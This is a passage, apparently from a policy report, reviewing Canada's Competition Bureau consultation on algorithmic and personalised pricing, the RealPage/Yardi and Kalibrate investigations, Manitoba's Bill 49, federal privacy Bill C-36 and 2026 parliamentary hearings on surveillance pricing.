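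MacKay's own explanation fits ICLE's version better. In an interview in WOUB's *Online pricing algorithms are gaming the system* (2022), he said that a slower firm has little reason to start a price war if a faster rival will undercut its new price within perhaps 15 minutes.

The two-seller example shows how this can raise both prices. Suppose a slower seller sets its price first, and a faster seller's software always responds with the price that earns the faster seller the most in that period. The slower seller knows that if it cuts its price, the software will cut too, so its best choice is about $35.70. The faster seller then charges about $33.90. Both prices are above the competitive level of $33.30, and both sellers earn more.

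The slower seller only needs to know how its rival's software will respond, and neither seller has agreed to anything or punished the other. According to Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms*, firms can commit to these responses in the short run because they are written into software. Even a ban on tacit collusion might not cover software that raises prices this way, which matters for the Bureau's question about the law.

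#### Rents and shared software

Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied landlords who used software to set rents. ICLE reported that these landlords cut rents faster than others during the 2008 recession and kept more of their apartments occupied. In the recovery, they raised rents more aggressively and accepted more vacancies. The researchers' model suggested that the landlords priced as if they were maximising their joint profit, which added about $25 a month to the average rent.

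These results concern competitors who share a supplier, and provide little evidence on whether separate programs can learn to coordinate. ICLE argued that reputable suppliers avoid passing sensitive data between clients, and that hotels in one US case often overrode the software's recommendations. In another case, casino hotels had adopted the software over a period of 14 years, which made a secret agreement implausible. ICLE had filed briefs supporting the defendants in both cases.

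Rental software may work differently. Marty and Warin described US lawsuits alleging that the supplier RealPage used private data from competing landlords to push rents up by 5% or more. They also cited the European Court of Justice's 2016 *Eturas* ruling, about a booking system whose operator capped travel agencies' discounts at 3%. The court held that agencies could be liable if they knew of the cap and did not object. The ruling does not bind Canadian courts, but it shows how judges might infer coordination between competitors who never spoke to each other.

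### Who gains from personalised prices?

Many respondents objected to personalised pricing because they couldn't tell how sellers set prices. One called it a "black box" in a comment from the What We Heard report, quoted by CKOM. Another compared the practice to surveillance and said it harmed vulnerable people most. ITIF agreed that unexplained prices damage trust but called this a communication failure, not a competition problem.

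The economic dispute is mainly about how much competition there is. Marty and Warin started with a monopolist that knows exactly what each customer would pay and so keeps the whole gain from every sale. ICLE replied with a model by Brian Albrecht in which several firms have the same detailed data. Each firm can identify the customers who would readily buy from a competitor and must offer them a very low price.

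A small example shows how both can be right. Suppose two shops sell an item that costs them $4, and both know every customer's preferences. A customer who doesn't care which shop they use will pay about $4, because either shop will undercut any higher price. A customer who would pay $3 more to stay with their usual shop can end up paying $7, because the other shop will offer them the item for about $4. If only the usual shop has data on that customer, its rival may not make that offer, and the usual shop could then charge more than $7.

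Marty and Warin described a loyalty penalty, in which long-standing customers face rising prices while new ones get discounts. They noted that researchers had documented it in telecoms and insurance, and thought algorithms would make it easier to impose by identifying who is unlikely to leave. ITIF stressed that charging customers different prices may also give first-time buyers and people on tight budgets discounts that a single price would rule out. Option consommateurs feared that sellers would instead use customer data to charge each person as much as possible, which would hurt most when people already struggle to afford groceries.

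The most useful evidence in the submissions comes from Liftago, a European ride-hailing platform where drivers bid for each trip and passengers choose between offers. Nicholas Buchholz and colleagues (2025) used those choices to estimate how much each passenger valued time and money, then simulated what would happen if the platform set personalised prices instead. As ICLE reported the results:

- 62.5% of passengers would be better off.
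- Passengers as a group would lose 2.5% of their consumer surplus, with the losses falling mainly on those least sensitive to price.
- The platform's profits would rise threefold.
- Passengers would take 20% fewer trips because of higher prices.

Most of the loss came from the platform's new power to set prices for both passengers and drivers, rather than from personalisation itself. This supports ICLE's point that market structure matters. It also means counting winners is a poor guide to whether consumers benefit overall, because a minority can lose more than the majority gains.

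The Canadian Chamber of Commerce also argued that personalised discounts discourage coordination, because each firm can expand its sales by making individual offers. This is plausible if rivals cannot see those offers, but it would not hold if they all used one supplier that could see them.

The first theme in the What We Heard report, that dynamic pricing makes markets more efficient, does not establish who benefits. ICLE cited a study of Uber in Houston by Juan Camilo Castillo, who found that surge pricing benefited riders at every income level, although drivers lost a little. But Kevin Williams found that on US air routes with only one airline, dynamic pricing raised output by about 3%, revenue by 8% and total welfare by about 1%, while consumer surplus for passengers fell by roughly 6%.

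### The remedies respondents proposed

Some respondents wanted the government to ban all algorithmic pricing. That would stop harmful uses, but also useful ones such as automatic markdowns on food about to expire. In the Liftago simulation, a narrower ban on only personalised prices would have made passengers better off as a group but most of them individually worse off.

Others asked for disclosure. Marty and Warin pointed to a 2025 New York law that requires online sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. ITIF preferred voluntary disclosure, and the App Association wanted regulators to promote transparency and meaningful consent. A notice may prompt people to shop around, but they won't learn from it whether they are paying more than someone else. Option consommateurs wanted clearer requests for consent and suggested that Canada consider rules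 on manipulative design. It also wanted drip pricing to include any advertised price that customers cannot get, and sellers to be required to prove that their discounts are genuine.

Marty and Warin discussed auditing for collusion by having companies hand over their algorithms or records of pricing decisions. They warned that reading the code might reveal little, because a program can learn to coordinate without being told to. Regulators might have to run the program in a controlled simulation and see how it responds to a price cut. ITIF also supported targeted audits, as an alternative to broad restrictions.

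Marty and Warin suggested that competing firms might use separate software suppliers, or at least have separate data and models. Option consommateurs cited a recommendation from Chile's competition authority to prohibit software settings that maximise competitors' joint profit. Such a ban could stop a supplier from building a cartel's goal into its product, but it would not affect Calvano's programs, each of which maximised only its own profit.

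The most far-reaching idea Marty and Warin discussed was shifting the burden of proof. In a market with few firms, heavy use of algorithms, and high parallel prices that costs do not explain, the authority could presume coordination and require the firms to show that their algorithms work independently. ICLE opposed such presumptions because parallel prices can also result from ordinary competition. The rule could also miss the problem Brown and MacKay identified, because the retailers they studied could truthfully show that their programs were independent.

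Option consommateurs and other respondents supported data portability, the right to move one's data from one company to another. It could reduce the loyalty penalty by letting a rival see enough about a customer to make a competitive offer. Quebec already had such a right, but Option consommateurs noted that Canada had no nationwide equivalent in July 2025. According to Lexpert, respondents also suggested interoperability, which lets competing services work together. The App Association warned that forcing companies to share data without safeguards could harm privacy and security.

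ICLE, ITIF and the Canadian Chamber of Commerce thought existing law was enough, and the App Association opposed special rules for pricing tools without strong evidence of harm. ICLE still wanted the Bureau to monitor fuel, airlines, ride-hailing, e-commerce and housing, and to consider investigating if unexplained price increases coincided with firms adopting algorithms. To spot this, the Bureau would need to know which firms had adopted algorithms and when. Assad and colleagues had to infer this from prices.

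## Enforcement, guidance and Parliament after the consultation

The What We Heard report of January 2026 resulted directly from the consultation, but much of the related enforcement and political activity had other causes. The Bureau was already investigating pricing software for landlords and petrol stations when the consultation opened. Governments and MPs later took up personalised pricing mainly because of concerns about food prices and privacy. The Competition Bureau (2025) said that the replies would help inform its future work and priorities on competition and AI, without saying how.

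### The rental software investigation

In January 2025, the Bureau began investigating whether landlords' software was harming competition. Tenants and advocacy groups had complained, and the US Justice Department had sued the software supplier RealPage, according to an article by the law firm McMillan on Mondaq. The Bureau looked at revenue management software, which recommends rents to landlords, from RealPage and its competitor Yardi. It examined three practices:

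- collecting landlords' non-public data and pooling them to generate recommendations
- using rules in the algorithm that could artificially inflate recommended rents
- making recommendations easier to accept than to reject, or penalising landlords who rejected them.

These practices could reinforce one another. Pooled data would help the software find the rents that maximise the landlords' joint profit, and pressure to accept those rents would discourage landlords from undercutting one another. A rule that inflates recommendations could keep rents up even when demand is weak.

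The Bureau considered abuse of dominance and the civil agreements provision. It called the case a civil investigation, though the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reports that the Bureau also considered the criminal provisions.

On November 10, 2025, the Competition Bureau closed its investigation into RealPage and Yardi because too few landlords used the software to cause substantial harm. Use had grown gradually after the products arrived in Canada, then fallen significantly from late 2024 as public concern increased. The announcement included no adoption figures. In its position statement, the Bureau wrote that "relatively low adoption" had left it "unable to demonstrate such substantial harm", according to DLA Piper's *Competition Bureau closes investigation into RealPage and Yardi* (2025).

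The effect of pricing software on rents depends on how widely landlords use it. Suppose a city has 1,000 similar apartments that rent for $2,000 a month, and the software adds $100 to the rent of each apartment it covers. If it covers 100 apartments, the average rent rises by $10, and tenants can look for a cheaper home among the other 900. If it covers 600, the average rises by $60, and tenants have only 400 cheaper alternatives. The landlords of those 400 may then raise their rents too, because they face less competition.

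The relevant market is local, so low adoption across Canada could hide heavy use in one neighbourhood. Without figures for individual cities, outsiders can't tell how close any city came to the level of use that would have led the Bureau to act.

According to DLA Piper, the abuse of dominance case also faltered because the Bureau could not conclude that the firms were dominant in either revenue management software or rental housing. Dominance is awkward to test for a software supplier, because any harm falls on tenants, in a market where the supplier may not rent out any housing.

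The Bureau closed the case but remained concerned about the software's effect on rents and said it would keep monitoring the market. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the Bureau may reopen the inquiry if it receives new information. Landlords had started to abandon the software before the investigation began, and they could return to it.

Private litigation could also test the legality of using RealPage's software to set rents. A proposed Canadian class action alleges that more than a dozen landlords and property managers conspired to use the software to raise rents, and seeks compensation for tenants who may have overpaid since 2009, according to Mondaq. As of December 2025, no Canadian court had ruled on the Bureau's views about algorithmic pricing, according to DLA Piper.

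In the US case, by contrast, the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement in November 2025 that would restrict the data RealPage can use, require it to redesign some pricing features and put it under a court-approved monitor, according to Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*. Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Settles Its Algorithmic Price-Fixing Case Against RealPage* (2025) reports that RealPage did not admit liability. The company did, however, accept obligations that the Canadian Bureau could only recommend.

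### What the Bureau told landlords and software suppliers

When it closed the rental case, the Bureau advised landlords to review their practices and suppliers to review their products. Norton Rose Fulbright lists the questions it told them to ask:

- Does the software use competitors' non-public or competitively sensitive information, such as lease terms, rents, vacancies or discounts?
- Does it affect a landlord's ability to reject or override a recommendation, or penalise the landlord for doing so?
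- Does it artificially inflate recommendations, for example by setting a minimum price or limiting the number of apartments on offer?
- Does it disclose non-public, commercially sensitive information about competitors?

The first question also covers a supplier that never shows one landlord another's rents but uses those rents to calculate a recommendation. In an article on Mondaq, McMillan reads the guidance as treating this as a concern even if the data are anonymous. DLA Piper advises firms to insist that suppliers aggregate competitors' data and wait before using them. This would reduce the risk but, on McMillan's reading, might not remove it.

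The Bureau also objects to a supplier telling a client whether that client's rivals use the software. The objection makes sense, because a landlord that knows its competitors follow the same recommendations has less reason to fear that they will undercut it. McMillan points out that this makes it harder for suppliers to advertise, since a list of well-known clients helps to win new ones.

McMillan's other complaint is about minimum prices, which firms often set for ordinary reasons. The complaint is fair when a landlord chooses a minimum to cover its own costs. A minimum that the supplier builds into every client's software is more worrying because it limits how far each client can cut rents.

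All four questions are about software that several landlords share or that handles competitors' private data. They would do little to stop separate programs from learning to keep prices high using only public prices and their own records.

### The petrol-station investigation

The Bureau's other investigation concerns Kalibrate, which gives petrol stations pricing guidance and information about their competitors. In July 2024, the Bureau obtained a Federal Court order for records and written information from the company. The Bureau is investigating whether Kalibrate has abused a dominant position by using an algorithm that contains competitors' non-public data to give stations reasons to compete less on price. According to Mondaq, it is also examining whether Kalibrate has made agreements that substantially harm competition.

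In May 2026, the Competition Bureau still listed the case as ongoing, with no conclusion of wrongdoing.

Petrol stations already post their prices where competitors can see them, so the case may depend on what the non-public data added. The number of stations using the pricing software will probably matter again, especially in small areas like the two-station towns in the German study.

### Two sets of draft guidelines

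The Bureau also proposed new guidelines for businesses in every sector. Its draft on anti-competitive conduct and agreements was open for comment from October 31, 2025 to January 29, 2026, and the comment period for its draft *Cartel Enforcement Guidelines* runs from July 15 to September 13, 2026. The Bureau had not listed a final version of either by July 18, 2026.

The first draft covers the civil rules. Its proposed presumption of anti-competitive purpose would not have changed the outcome of the rental case, because the Bureau could not show the harm that the presumption depends on.

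The cartel draft covers criminal agreements and lists shared algorithms as possible evidence of one. The criminal offence doesn't depend on harm, so low adoption is no defence. Two small landlords who agreed to follow the same software's recommendations could commit the offence even if together they owned only 1% of a city's apartments.

The consultation doesn't seem to have prompted either draft. Parliament had recently rewritten the civil provisions, so the Bureau probably needed new guidance on them anyway. Replies to the consultation may have influenced the wording, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

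### Manitoba's law and the federal privacy bill

The investigations and draft guidelines mostly concern coordination between competitors. A province acted first on personalised pricing. On March 17, 2026, the Manitoba government (2026) introduced Bill 49, which it said would ban retailers from using people's data to charge them more. It acted even though nobody had reported the practice in Manitoba, according to Canadian Grocer's *Manitoba bill targets technology that could alter grocery prices for some shoppers* (2026).

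The bill received royal assent on June 1 (Torys, *Manitoba introduces algorithmic pricing and public sector AI regulation*, 2026). It amends Manitoba's consumer protection law, so the province can act without showing that a firm is dominant or that competition has been harmed.

As introduced by the government, the Legislative Assembly of Manitoba's *The Business Practices Amendment Act* (2026) defines personalised algorithmic pricing as the use of an algorithm to set, recommend or vary a price for a specific consumer because of data about that person. The data can include browsing history, income, credit history, health, location and the dates the person gets paid.

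Under that text, it is an unfair practice for an online retailer to use such pricing to raise what a customer pays. It is also unfair for a shop with electronic shelf labels to charge more at the till than the label showed because of data about the shopper. This addresses one of the concerns Option consommateurs raised in the federal consultation, although the bill does not refer to the Bureau's work.

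An online seller can still charge the higher price with the customer's express consent. It must prominently explain the reason in clear language, and the customer must then take a clear step to accept. Few people would knowingly agree to pay more because of their own data, so the consent requirement may come close to a ban in practice.

Discounts are harder to deal with. In the earlier example, three customers would pay $10, $8 and $5 for the same item. A seller could set a standard price of $10 and send personal discounts of $2 and $5 to the other two. The first customer would still pay more than the other two, but the seller could argue that it never used personal data to raise anyone's price. The bill also prohibits taking advantage of a consumer by charging them more than others pay because of personalised pricing. That might cover these discounts, but a court may have to decide.

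Corporate fines under Manitoba's business practices law can reach $300,000 for a first offence, according to *Manitoba plans to outlaw charging consumers different prices for the same goods* (Reevely, 2026). Torys puts the maximum for repeat offenders at $1 million and adds that directors and officers can be personally liable. The bill left the effective date of the new rules to be set later by proclamation.

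Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, said he would not follow Manitoba, according to Toronto Metropolitan University (2026). But the province's human rights commission warned that surveillance pricing could violate Ontario's Human Rights Code (Dino, 2026). The Code could apply if a seller's use of data led it to charge some groups more than others.

The federal government chose to address surveillance pricing through privacy law. On June 15, 2026, the minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, introduced Bill C-36, which would replace the main federal privacy law for businesses. Stan (2026) reported in *Canada proposes privacy overhaul that would curb surveillance pricing* that the bill would restrict the practice. However, the bill does not use the term "surveillance pricing", according to The Canadian Press' *Surveillance pricing could lead to more expensive groceries for some, MPs hear*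 (2026). The government says the bill could be used to tackle the practice, so its effect would depend largely on how regulators apply its general rules on personal data.

The privacy bill was still before Parliament in November 2026. Rules on surveillance pricing were unlikely to take effect before 2028, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada’s new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026). Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) gives about 2030 as the expected start date for the law itself. It puts the maximum fine at $25 million or 5% of global revenue and notes that the Privacy Commissioner would not enforce the law.

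### The House of Commons ethics committee

That month, the House of Commons ethics committee heard evidence for a study of artificial intelligence in algorithmic pricing. Much of the evidence was about personalised prices.

On November 16, Sarah-Louise Ruder of the University of the Fraser Valley told MPs that people with religious or health-based food restrictions could pay more for groceries, and that this had already happened in the United States. These shoppers have fewer alternatives, so a seller who can identify them has less reason to offer a low price. Renjie Butalid of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gave the example of a parent who urgently needs baby formula. He wanted a clear line between prices that reflect market conditions and prices based on personal information, The Canadian Press reported.

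The Bureau acknowledged in 2025 that this distinction can be hard to see in practice. A parent who sees a higher price for baby formula may not know whether the shop raised it for everyone during a shortage or only for someone who had searched for formula three times that evening.

The Privacy Commissioner appeared on November 23. According to the *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026), privacy law already sets relevant limits. A business may use personal information only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. It also needs meaningful consent, which means people must understand the purposes and consequences of the use.

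Toronto Metropolitan University reads privacy law more narrowly, as governing consent to the collection of data but not to their use in setting prices. The Commissioner more persuasively says that consent must cover both. A shop that collects purchase records for a loyalty programme can't assume that its customers have also agreed to let it use those records to set their prices.

The Privacy Commissioner's office had received no complaints about algorithmic pricing. This is weak evidence that the practice is rare, because people can't complain about a personalised price if they don't know they are seeing one. The Commissioner made a similar point about awareness and wanted people to be warned when sellers target them this way, according to The Canadian Press' *Privacy commissioner calls for transparency on surveillance pricing* (2026).

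The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada planned to open a consultation within weeks and issue formal guidance in the following months. It was also funding a study of how video game companies use players' data to estimate how much those players would pay for in-game purchases. The guidance will explain the current law, so it could affect businesses well before Bill C-36 does.

The privacy office and the Competition Bureau belong to a forum of digital regulators, whose members had identified algorithmic pricing as a possible area for joint work. Cooperation would be useful because neither agency covers the whole problem. A business could obtain proper consent to use personal data and still use it to drive out a competitor, or it could misuse personal data without having any market power.

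On November 30, Air Canada, Ticketmaster, Amazon, Walmart and a group representing Canadian retailers all told the committee that they did not use surveillance pricing. Their explanations differed, as The Canadian Press' *Air Canada, Amazon, Walmart among companies denying use of surveillance pricing* (2026) reports:

- Air Canada called the practice "wrong".
- Ticketmaster said that event organisers determine ticket prices.
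- Amazon said that it did not use personal information to charge customers more, or let independent sellers in its store do so.
- Walmart said that it did not take part in "surveillance, surge or personalized pricing".

Walmart's denial is the broadest. Amazon's answer, as quoted, leaves room for personal discounts, and Ticketmaster's is partly about who sets the price.

MPs asked Walmart about its patents. The US advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative had reported that one covers using facial recognition and heart-rate monitors to work out which products a customer likes. Another covers tracking purchases of children's items to estimate the children's ages and family size, and varying prices accordingly. Walmart replied that a patent describes an idea and does not mean the company has used it or decided to. Companies do patent many things they never sell, but the patents show that Walmart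 considered the technology worth protecting, and shoppers have no easy way to check whether it is in use.

### The Bureau's work on grocery prices

The Bureau returned to personalised pricing as part of a wider examination of the food supply chain, launched on June 16, 2026 (Competition Bureau, 2026). Its scope includes loyalty programmes and pricing algorithms, according to Inside Logistics' *Competition Bureau launches review of Canada’s food supply chain*. Blakes' *Competition Bureau launches examination on competition in Canada’s food supply chain* (2026) notes that the launch came five days after the government published a national food security strategy. The strategy is therefore a more likely reason for the examination than the pricing consultation, even though the subjects overlap.

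On November 30, the same day the companies appeared before MPs, the Bureau published an update based on consultations with nearly 200 businesses, organisations and consumers. They raised concerns about personalised and dynamic prices, loyalty discounts and offers that require shoppers to buy several items. The Bureau said increasingly complex pricing could be making prices harder to compare, according to The Canadian Press' *Competition Bureau says Canadians concerned about complex grocery pricing practices* (2026).

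Like the What We Heard report, the update records what people told the Bureau. It does not establish that any grocer sets personalised prices. Some respondents wanted shops to display standardised unit prices, such as the price per 100 grams. Only Quebec requires this. Unit prices would help shoppers compare packages of different sizes, but would not show whether someone else is paying less for the same package.

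The Bureau expects to publish its final report on the food supply chain, with recommendations for policymakers, in spring 2027.
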